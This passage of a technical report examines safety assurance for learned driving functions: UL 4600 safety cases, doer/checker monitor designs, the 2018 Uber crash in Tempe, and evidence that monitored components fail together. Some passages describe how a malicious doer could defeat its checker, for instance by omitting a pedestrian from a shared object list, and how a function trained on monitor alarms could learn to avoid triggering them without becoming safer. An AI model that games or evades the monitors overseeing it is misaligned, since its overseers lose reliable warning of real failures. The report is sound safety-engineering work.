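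The case also needs safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when one of its claims might be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, from leading ones, such as the rate at which sensors malfunction. Suppose a case allows one collision of a certain kind in 100 million kilometres, and one happens within the fleet's first 10 million. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one collision by then is about 10 per cent, so a single collision is weak evidence against it. The chance of two or more is about 0.5 per cent, so after a second collision within that distance the developer should doubt the claim, and might ground the fleet while looking for the cause.

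The Robot Report notes that UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria for safety, no performance criteria and no benchmarks for road tests. The standard also explicitly excludes the question of how much risk society should accept.

UL's *Intent and key principles* describes UL 4600 as technology neutral, and Koopman's page confirms that it requires no specific technology or design approach. The standard therefore permits, but does not require, a doer/checker design, in which one component proposes actions and a more trusted one may veto them. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and an early member of the panel that voted on the standard, told Mobility Engineering, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

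### Koopman's argument for a doer and a checker

Koopman's reasons for favouring the doer/checker design apply whichever standard a developer follows. He starts with two problems familiar from aviation, the limits of testing and the lack of traceable requirements in a learned function. Both are worse in a vehicle that adapts in service, because the system to be validated keeps changing.

In 2017 Koopman proposed that developers show the vehicle stays within a set of safety envelopes, instead of trying to show that the driving software is correct. An envelope is a boundary around the states in which some aspect of driving, such as the distance to the car ahead, is safe. Each one is only a partial specification, so engineers can write it without defining good driving in general. The vehicle may drive freely where every envelope classifies the state as safe. If any envelope classifies it as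 unsafe, the vehicle must carry out a validated fail-safe action. There may be states that no envelope classifies, and in those he would require a human supervisor.

As in Simplex, engineers build the checker with conventional methods and can leave the doer unverified. The design depends on checking being easier than driving, and Koopman claims only that there is "reason to believe" it is.

A simple checker forbids some safe actions. For example, it might keep a wide margin around obstacles to simplify its calculations, which would prevent a car from entering a narrow alley that it could fit through. A checker that allows the car to enter has to be more complex, and engineers must develop the added logic to the same high integrity.

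Letting the doer overrule the checker when the doer is confident, as a way to escape this trade-off, makes the doer safety-critical again, because a faulty doer can also be confident. Koopman calls this the command override anti-pattern. He also warns against a checker that relies on the doer's report of its own health. A common example of such a report is a heartbeat, a regular signal that the doer's computer is running, which a hardware timer can keep sending after much of the driving software has crashed. If the checker covers only some dangers, safety depends on the doer for the others, whether or not the designers realise it.

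To find such gaps, he recommends imagining that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design and is trying to cause the worst possible accident. If the doer could succeed, it is safety-relevant, and developers must either build it with corresponding rigour or produce strong evidence that the scenario won't occur.

The test exposes a gap in the brake limiter from the ISO 26262 example, which cuts off a braking request after two seconds. A malicious network would repeatedly release the brakes for an instant and brake again until the van stopped on the motorway. The limiter therefore also has to block further requests for a while or limit the total speed lost over a longer period. An ordinary software fault could cause the same on-and-off braking, so assuming malice is useful even if nobody expects sabotage.

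### A fragment of the safety case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for safety cases of autonomous systems for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. They build each case from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A side claim explains why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. Their monitor template has claims about a learned sensor, the guards that detect when it leaves its permitted region, and the recovery. They write that the template's structure is ordinary and that the difficult reasoning is in the side claim, where the developer must show that the parts work together.

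They also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. For the claim that a lidar detects every car, a trial in which it misses a black car is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to think the claim is false. If all the trials took place in dry weather, that is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the support for the claim without showing it to be false.

A similar fragment for a driverless van might support the claim that, whatever path the learned planner proposes, the van will not hit a solid object that was in its way early enough for it to stop.

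| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The checker rejects every path that would touch an object in its picture of the road | A proof of the geometric test, and code developed to ASIL D | The check takes so long that the van has already moved on |
| After a rejection, the van brakes to a stop along the last path that the checker accepted | Braking tests on wet and dry roads, with the van loaded and empty | Ice, or somebody stepping into that path during the stop |
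| The checker's picture contains every solid object within stopping distance | Trials that measure how often the lidar misses objects, by size, surface and weather | Fog, or a surface that reflects little laser light |
| Side claim: these three claims are sufficient | Analysis of shared causes, and tests in which engineers make the planner send the worst commands they can devise | The planner can reach the brakes by another route, or one cause blinds both planner and checker |

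Conventional methods handle the first two rows well. The third is different because it describes how well a sensor and its software capture an open road. In the Adelard notation, a claim that the developer asserts without justification becomes an assumption. A developer in a hurry could leave the third row as an assumption, and the diagram would still look complete. But if the lidar misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the van may drive at that pedestrian regardless of the proof in the first row.

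### Checking the path and checking the picture

The Autonomous (2021), an industry group, lists four checks on a planned path: for collision, instability, lane departure and speeding. Some need very little information. If the planner proposes that a van take a bend of 30 metres' radius at 15 metres per second, the van needs a sideways acceleration of 15²/30 = 7.5 m/s². Tyres usually cannot provide that on a wet road, so the checker rejects the path without using any data about the van's surroundings. The speeding check also needs a map of the speed limits, while the collision check needs the position of everything nearby.

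Even a precise rule gives the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues cite Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of equations for safe driving, as an example of a sophisticated monitor. Its rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap:

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Here *v₁* is the van's speed and *v₂* that of the car ahead. The van takes a time *ρ* to react and may accelerate at *a* while reacting. It then brakes at *b₁* or harder, and the car ahead brakes at *b₂* at most. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b₁* = 6 and *b₂* = 8 m/s², the van must keep a gap of 22 metres. If the car ahead is really travelling at 15 metres per second, the gap should be about 33 metres. A checker that overestimates that car's speed by 5 metres per second would therefore accept a gap 11 metres too short, even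 though it calculates the gap correctly from the speeds it is given.

Koopman makes the same distinction between planning and perception. In 2019 he thought that a doer/checker design might make planning safe, but called the validation of learned perception more problematic. If the checker takes its list of objects from the doer, a malicious doer can defeat it by leaving a pedestrian off the list. If the checker does its own perception, it faces the same difficulty as the pedestrian detector did under ISO 26262. A lidar check for solid objects was one way to address that difficulty.

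*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a doer/checker design in which the main controller does the perception and sends each proposed action to a small monitor, with evidence that the action is safe. The monitor only has to check the evidence. To show that the road is clear for 40 metres, for example, the controller could submit lidar readings that came back from beyond that distance. The monitor would confirm that the readings came from the lidar and that they span the lane without large gaps. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, the gaps at 40 metres are about 14 centimetres wide, so a person could not stand in one unseen, although a thin post could. A malicious controller cannot fake a clear road, and the monitor does not need to recognise pedestrians. The lidar can still be wrong, and the check does not show whether someone is about to step into the lane.

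Bloomfield and colleagues classify their guards by what they monitor. An environment guard detects conditions the learned sensor cannot handle, such as darkness, which a simple photocell can detect. A health guard detects signs of trouble inside the learned component, and a behaviour guard checks that its outputs stay within permitted limits. Behaviour guards can miss failures in which a small change in the input sharply changes a network's output while every value stays within the limits.

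One confidence measure that Bloomfield and colleagues discuss comes from the network itself. The network outputs a prediction *P* and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and during training the developers score it on *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the right answer. A network that expects to be wrong can lower *c* to mix more of the right answer into its scored output, and a penalty for low *c* stops it from doing so every time. Developers can use *c* to detect unfamiliar conditions, but because it is not a probability, they have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the model changes. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a confidence value computed as part of the prediction is diverse enough to serve as the only guard. Koopman raises a similar objection to a doer that diagnoses its own health.

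Where no single sensor and guard can be good enough, they suggest requiring confidence in the vehicle's overall model of its surroundings. The vehicle predicts what each sensor should report next and compares the prediction with the reading. If only one sensor disagrees, that sensor is probably at fault. If most disagree, the surroundings have changed, and the vehicle updates the model. They calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors has a recall of 0.991 if each sensor has a recall of 0.9, meaning that it finds nine objects in ten.

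That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If 2 per cent of objects are of a kind that all five sensors miss, and the sensors fail independently on the rest, with each still finding nine in ten objects overall, the vote misses about 2.5 per cent of objects instead of 0.9 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues expect some dependence and give a kind of object absent from the training data as one cause.

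### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with the company's experimental self-driving system, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

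The car approached at 45 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. It classified her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By then the situation was beyond what Uber allowed its braking system to handle, and the design ruled out emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. The system relied on the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

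By a rough calculation, full braking 1.2 seconds before the crash would not have prevented it, but would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour, or about 25 if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to act. This assumes that the car was still travelling at 45 miles per hour and could brake at 7 m/s², in which case it needed 29 metres to stop and had 24. The NTSB found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of the tests.

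The car also had Volvo's built-in forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which covered pedestrians and cyclists. Because Uber had not developed this system, it was probably more independent of Uber's software than a checker from Uber's own team would have been. But it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber explained that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not at the time build its system on top of Volvo's braking.

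Two systems that can both operate the brakes create a conflict. Volvo's could have stopped the car in the middle of a manoeuvre that Uber's planner had timed correctly. A doer/checker design resolves this by letting the checker override the doer and accepting some unnecessary stops. Uber instead disabled the Volvo functions, which left the operator as the only monitor when its software misjudged a pedestrian. The NTSB judged that deactivating them "without replacing their full capabilities removed a layer of safety redundancy". After the crash, Uber made the Volvo functions available while its own system was driving, which the NTSB counted as an added layer of redundancy.

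How much an independent brake would have helped depends on when it reacted. If the car was in the middle of the 4.1-metre lane and Herzberg was walking at 1.4 metres per second, she entered the lane about 1.5 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 m/s², the car had to start 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. A checker that reacts only to objects in its own lane would thus have had about a tenth of a second to spare, although braking slightly late would still have greatly reduced the impact speed. To stop reliably, the checker also has to track sideways movement. For somebody running across at 3 metres per second, it would have to brake while the person was more than 4 metres to the side, in the middle of the next lane, where other cars routinely drive. Even a checker that doesn't classify objects therefore has to estimate where they are going, which Uber's system failed to do correctly.

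Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). That would have been enough time for the car to stop at a gentle 2.5 m/s². But the claim comes from Uber, which revised the software after studying this crash, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

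UL published UL 4600 two years after the crash, and the standard would not have covered Uber's safety argument. Its scope excludes human supervision, including road tests of prototypes whose safety argument relies on a human driver. Writing a safety case might still have helped, because someone would have had to state what would happen if the software misjudged a pedestrian, and the only available answer was that one operator would notice in time. Fortune reports that the Uber unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan, so no one was clearly responsible for raising the question.

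### Who assesses the case

Koopman's page describes two kinds of assessment under UL 4600. In a self-assessment, experts within the development team judge the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, then mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether its claims trace to evidence. UL called the self-assessment a "self-audit" until the second edition.

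In a doer/checker design, the people who judge whether the lidar and the camera could fail together may be colleagues of those who chose them. The independent assessor would notice if the analysis of shared causes of failure were missing, but may not be the best person to judge whether it is correct. The voting panel, whose members came from developers, suppliers, assessment firms, consumer groups, universities and government, disagreed most about who should certify the finished vehicle.

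Developers do not have to publish the safety case or show it to anyone outside. The assessment report states how far the developer has conformed to the standard but omits the case's contents, so readers cannot see what the developer claimed about the checker or how strong the evidence was. A company also called UL sells assessments, but it is separate from the organisation that writes the standard, and developers may choose a different assessor.

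Conformance to UL 4600 does not mean that anyone has measured the vehicle's accident rate or judged its risk acceptable to the public. UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and its lists of prompts as non-exhaustive.

### Objections to safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want the vehicle on the road, and they may look for evidence that supports a claim they have already made. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt. They recommend that teams openly record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, or write a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. For their own templates, they held two workshops where outside specialists looked for defeaters. The specialists objected that a guard might be so sensitive that its interventions make the rest of the system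 unsafe, and that a guard and sensor might perform poorly in the same situations. Such workshops protect against bias better than a developer's good intentions, provided the people invited are willing to object. Bloomfield and colleagues say they are still researching a detailed process for finding defeaters systematically.

Some in the industry complain about the amount of work UL 4600 requires, since the third edition runs to 291 pages. The reply in Mobility Engineering is that developers only have to do what matters for their vehicle, and that the standard is long so that nobody misses anything. This is reasonable, but the developer is also the first to judge what matters.

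A safety case can also go out of date, and Wagner and Carlan write that an argument that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety. They propose a live safety case, in which software links each claim to current test results and indicators and finds the claims that a change affects. If the van's developer replaced the lidar, for instance, the third row of the fragment would lack evidence until new trials were complete. Wagner and Carlan both work for Edge Case Research, a company that helps developers with safety cases, so they have an interest in the method. Their warning still holds, and it matters most for learned functions, which developers retrain often.

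It is harder to say how much confidence a finished safety case deserves. Bloomfield and colleagues would like to calculate it from the strength of the evidence and the remaining doubts, but they describe this as very much a research topic. In practice, assessors often judge confidence qualitatively, addressing defeaters until they consider the remaining doubts insignificant and then calling the confidence "adequate". Two competent assessors could read the same trials of a lidar in fog and disagree about whether the checker's perception is good enough, and UL 4600 sets no numerical threshold that would settle the question.

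## Do a learned function and its monitor fail together?

A monitor prevents an accident only if it works when the learned function fails. Engineers can measure how often each one fails separately, but safety depends on how often both fail on the same demand, an occasion when the system has to respond correctly. Suppose a van's network misses an obstacle on 1 demand in 1,000, and the lidar check monitoring it also fails on 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 1,000,000. If the check instead misses 10 per cent of the obstacles that the network misses, both fail on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

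The same lidar check could produce either result. In a million demands, the network fails 1,000 times and so does the check. In the worse case, 100 of the check's failures coincide with the network's, while the other 900 happen when the network is right and do no harm. A test of the check alone would report 1 failure in 1,000 in both cases. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(function fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the function fails)

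and only a test of the two together can measure the last term.

### Why some situations are hard for both

Two components can fail together even when they share no parts and no fault spreads between them, because some situations are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of the van's demands occur in fog, where the network and the lidar check each miss 10 per cent of obstacles, and neither misses any in clear air. Each then fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall. If their failures within the fog are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or 1 in 10,000.

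To write this generally, let *f(x)* be the probability that the function fails in situation *x*, and *m(x)* the probability that the monitor fails there. If the two are independent once the situation is fixed, then averaging over all situations gives

P(both fail) = P(function fails) × P(monitor fails) + Cov(f, m)

The covariance, Cov(f, m), is positive when situations that are hard for the learned function tend to be hard for the monitor too. In the fog example the product is 0.000001 and the covariance is 0.000099, so the covariance accounts for 99 per cent of the joint failures.

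Eckhardt and Lee published a model of this kind in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. If the teams work in the same way, each situation is on average equally hard for both, so *f* and *m* are the same and the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty. Unless every situation is equally hard, this variance is positive and the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods, and showed that using different methods reduces joint failures.

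The covariance can also be negative. If the camera network fails only in low sun and the lidar fails only on dark, unreflective surfaces, the two might never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats this as possible but unlikely for separately written programs. Negative covariance is more plausible for two sensors that work on different physical principles, although they can still share a weakness, such as fog.

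### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence concerned conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a voter takes the majority result. By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was using the same approach for signalling around Gothenburg. Some advocates argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggested buying mail-order software from hobbyists.

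All these arguments assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, all from the same specification for part of a simplified anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 results, including that decision.

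They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Most radar scans show nothing unusual, so they estimated that a million unusual inputs represented about twenty years of operation.

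The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two inputs. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected under independence.

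Their counts imply that when one program failed on an input, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average failure rate of 0.07 per cent over all inputs. A second program used as a monitor would therefore have missed about 26 times as many of the first one's failures as its own test record suggested.

Some of the shared faults came from programmers making the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot the case where the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that could explain these errors. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and the program by the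 most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They called its development process casual, its problem too small and its testing inadequate. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which the developers of six programs removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

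In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the published method and that their programs failed less often than those from the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because many of the coincident failures in their own programs came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Counting faults does not measure how often programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA team had published no test of independence. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

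Knight and Leveson's reply gives only their side and quotes their critics selectively. But a NASA-led group that included one of those critics, John Kelly, ran a similar experiment. It tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also found that they did not fail independently. That result supports Knight and Leveson more strongly than any of their rebuttals. All these experiments used small programs written by students, so the size of the effect in large professional systems is less certain than its existence.

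In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

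Experience in industry doesn't settle how much diversity helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diverse software, including several Airbus models. They thought it reasonable to believe that diversity had contributed to this record, but found too little data to say how much. Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against errors in the requirements.

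### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which the covariance drops out of the calculation. The idea came from Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and it has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The other system is hard-wired and so much simpler that such a claim is at least conceivable.

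They call a component perfect if it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it operates. Let *p* be the probability that the complex function fails on a random demand, and *q* the probability that the monitor is not perfect. Their argument, applied to a function and its monitor, has four steps:

1. The system fails only if the function fails and the monitor misses the failure.
2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so the system can fail only if the function fails and the monitor is imperfect.
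3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect monitor misses every one of the function's failures.
4. Whether the monitor is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. The function's failure on a particular demand therefore gives no information about it, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

P(system fails) ≤ p × q

The hard situations that produced the covariance do not affect this bound, because step 3 already assumes that an imperfect monitor catches nothing. If the function fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000 on average. The 1 per cent expresses doubt about the monitor's design, not how often it fails. The bound averages over a 99 per cent chance that the monitor catches every failure and a 1 per cent chance that it catches none, in which case the system fails on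 1 demand in 1,000.

The two inputs need different evidence. To estimate *p*, engineers test the function on demands drawn in the same proportions as in real use. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Without evidence about the function, *p* has to be set to 1 and the bound is *q*. F3269 sets no minimum quality for the complex function, so a designer who does only what it requires has to rest the whole claim on the monitor.

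Evidence for *q* comes from a formal specification of what the monitor must do, a proof that the code does it, and tests without failure. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers must replace the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. A later paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, examines how the record of similar earlier systems can support such a figure. All of this favours a small monitor, as Sha's principle does.

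Guidelines for aircraft systems suggest that a level C function with a level A monitor can satisfy a level A requirement, and Littlewood and Rushby offer their result as a mathematical basis for this existing rule of thumb. But a level C function has gone through substantial assurance, so the rule gives less support for pairing a monitor with a function that has gone through none.

### Where doubt returns

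Nobody knows *p* and *q* exactly, and doubts about the two may be connected. If assessors see the function fail in testing, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and that the monitor's developers did too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also treat this dependence between beliefs as a problem the product bound leaves open.

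Littlewood and Rushby propose collecting such doubts in a separate term *C*, the probability of a common cause that defeats both components:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p × q

British nuclear regulators recommend claiming a failure probability no lower than 1 in 100,000 for such causes. With that value for *C*, a *p* of 1 in 1,000 and a *q* of 1 in 100, the system fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000. Improving both *p* and *q* to 1 in 10,000 makes their product a thousand times smaller but only halves the total, because *C* is unchanged. For road vehicles, developers use dependent failure analysis to find these common causes.

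Littlewood and Povyakalo suggested another approach, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent confident that *q* is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. This does not assume independence, but the remaining doubt of up to 15 per cent is large for a system that could kill people.

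A monitor can also meet its specification and still fail because the specification is wrong. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers had considered such rates physically implausible, so the monitor, as specified, treated them as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

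Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection can only describe how well a monitor checks a stated property. How well that property represents the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability. This limits the bound's use for an autonomous vehicle, because a proof of the checker's geometric test does not cover errors in its model of the road. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the checker and the planner, the covariance between their failures must be accounted for again.

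Unnecessary interventions require a separate claim, because only the monitor can cause them. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if these interventions are dangerous, as the blank displays were, the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as 1 in a million. Tests showing that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene unnecessarily could relax this requirement to around 1 in 1,000.

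### Training the function while its monitor stays the same

Many safety arguments multiply the rate at which the function creates hazards by the share of those hazards that the monitor fails to stop. Engineers would like to measure that share once and reuse it whenever they retrain the function. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used the CARLA driving simulator to test whether this reuse is valid.

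The driver was a neural network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Its monitor used conventional software and a lidar, a sensor the network did not use. The monitor estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead by comparing two successive lidar scans, and it triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to them. The team saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and did not change the monitor.

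They tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 trips at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. Every trip ran without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the team could not have told whether the monitor would have prevented that crash.

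They measured crashes per kilometre with and without the monitor, and the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. They call this share "coverage", but the word has a different meaning in F3269, so this report uses "catch rate" instead. Without the monitor, the two versions of the network that crashed least were C2 and C5.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 and C5 | Catch rate, C2 and C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 and C5 |
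| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 and 0.29 | 76% and 57% | 0.120 and 0.125 |
| 60 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.48 and 0.32 | 73% and 54% | 0.130 and 0.147 |
| 30 pedestrians, 30 vehicles | 0.69 and 0.51 | 75% and 60% | 0.173 and 0.204 |
| 60 pedestrians, 30 vehicles | 0.74 and 0.55 | 74% and 60% | 0.192 and 0.220 |

C5 alone was safer than C2 alone in all four kinds of traffic, but C5 with the monitor crashed more often than C2 with the monitor. In the lightest traffic, C2 alone would have crashed 50 times in 100 kilometres, and the monitor prevented 38 of those crashes, leaving 12. C5 alone would have crashed 29 times, and the monitor prevented between 16 and 17 of those crashes, leaving between 12 and 13. On net, the extra training removed only crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway.

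An engineer who measured the catch rate with C2 and applied it to C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. The simulations gave 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 per cent too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the function and monitor together whenever they retrain the function.

The monitor had its own sensor and shared no learned component with the network, but these usual precautions against common causes couldn't prevent this effect, because the catch rate depends on which hazards the function produces. This weakens F3269's aim of upgrading the complex function with little change to its certification. However, a geofence monitor that stops every approach to the fence has no blind spot where a retrained function's failures could concentrate. A monitor that may be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's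 sense has the same advantage, as long as the new function doesn't create situations the proof didn't cover, for example by flying faster.

The study has several limits, most of which Terrosi and colleagues point out. Without the monitor, the simulated car crashed roughly once every one to three kilometres, which gave them enough crashes to count, but a mature system might behave differently. The five stages all came from one training run, and the difference between C2 and C5 in the lightest traffic was only 4 per cent, which another run might reverse. With the monitor, C5 also crashed less than C1 at every level of traffic, so training did not make the car worse overall. The team presents the results as proof that the effect can happen and makes no claim about how common it is.

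The simulation also left out accidents that the monitor itself might cause. The monitor gave a false alarm in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the simulation's steps, which came ten times a second. If the alarms were evenly spread, that would be one every 10 to 25 seconds. A real car that braked each time would endanger the drivers behind it, so a usable monitor would have to be less sensitive and would probably catch fewer crashes.

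### When the monitor is also learned

Perhaps only another learned component can recognise some dangers, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. Nobody could credibly claim that a neural network for this task is perfect, since the task has no complete specification. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, *q*, the probability that the monitor is imperfect, is then effectively 1, and the bound is just the function's own failure rate. A learned monitor may still prevent many accidents, but the formula can't show this, so its developers have to measure how often it misses the function's failures.

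The table shows how much this matters when the function fails on 1 demand in 1,000. None of the monitors behind these figures was learned, so the figures illustrate the range but do not predict how a learned monitor would perform.

| Share of the function's failures that the monitor misses | Source of the figure | Both fail on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Independence, if the monitor also fails on 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 demand in 1,000,000 |
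| 1.8% | A second program in the experiment by Knight and Leveson | about 1 in 54,000 |
| 24% | The lidar monitor with C2 in light traffic, from Terrosi and colleagues | about 1 in 4,200 |
| 43% | The same monitor with C5 | about 1 in 2,300 |

To be 99 per cent confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of the function's failures, engineers need to see it catch about 460 failures without missing any. If the function fails on 1 demand in 1,000, those failures take about 460,000 demands to occur. The result supports a joint failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but 460,000 demands without a joint failure would have shown that directly, so looking only at the function's failures saves no testing. At the failure rates required of airliners, testing on this scale is infeasible, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*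 concludes that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at those rates.

Engineers can reduce testing by provoking failures, for instance by simulating thousands of hard cases, but the provoked failures have to occur in the same proportions as the natural ones. This is hard to check for any learned function, and the fall in the catch rate between C2 and C5 shows that the proportions can change with the next round of training.

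Two networks have further reasons to fail together. If developers train both on the same images, any unusual object missing from those images is new to both networks. If the same people labelled the images, both networks learn the same labelling mistakes. Running a second copy of the same network on slightly different data is unlikely to help much, because a pedestrian whom the network misses in fog will probably look much the same to it a tenth of a second later. That method does work well for some ordinary software faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite fault-tolerant Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software and survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many of those failures depended on the exact state of one machine.

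Programs written by large language models may also share faults. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that cheap generated code has led people to experiment again with many versions of one program. A model can produce a version far more quickly than Knight and Leveson's students, who spent an average of about 48 hours on each. But the students' 27 programs shared faults even though different people wrote them at universities 3,000 miles apart. Programs from a single model all depend on the same training, so their errors may well be more alike. If the same model writes both a program and its monitor, a misreading of the requirements could appear in both. Using different models, or writing the monitor by hand, should reduce this risk, but only a count of joint failures would show by how much.

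Training can also increase the dependence between the function and its monitor after the developers have measured it. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the function would further lower the share of failures the monitor catches. It plausibly would, because the function would learn to avoid failures that set off alarms but get no signal from those that don't. Alarms would then become less frequent even if the vehicle were no safer.

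## How regulators judge independence

Nobody can test for independence at the failure rates that airliners need, so aviation authorities judge it from a system's design and development. They have done this for decades with conventional software but are more cautious about learned functions. Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still expect evidence about a network even when a monitor is in place. Road authorities differ more. In Europe an authority reviews an automated vehicle before anyone can sell it, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

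### Independent functions and independent items

Aircraft engineers set design assurance levels with two documents from the standards body SAE: ARP4754A, on developing aircraft systems, and ARP4761, on assessing their safety. They first assign a level to each function, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway, and then to the individual pieces of software and hardware, called items, that carry it out.

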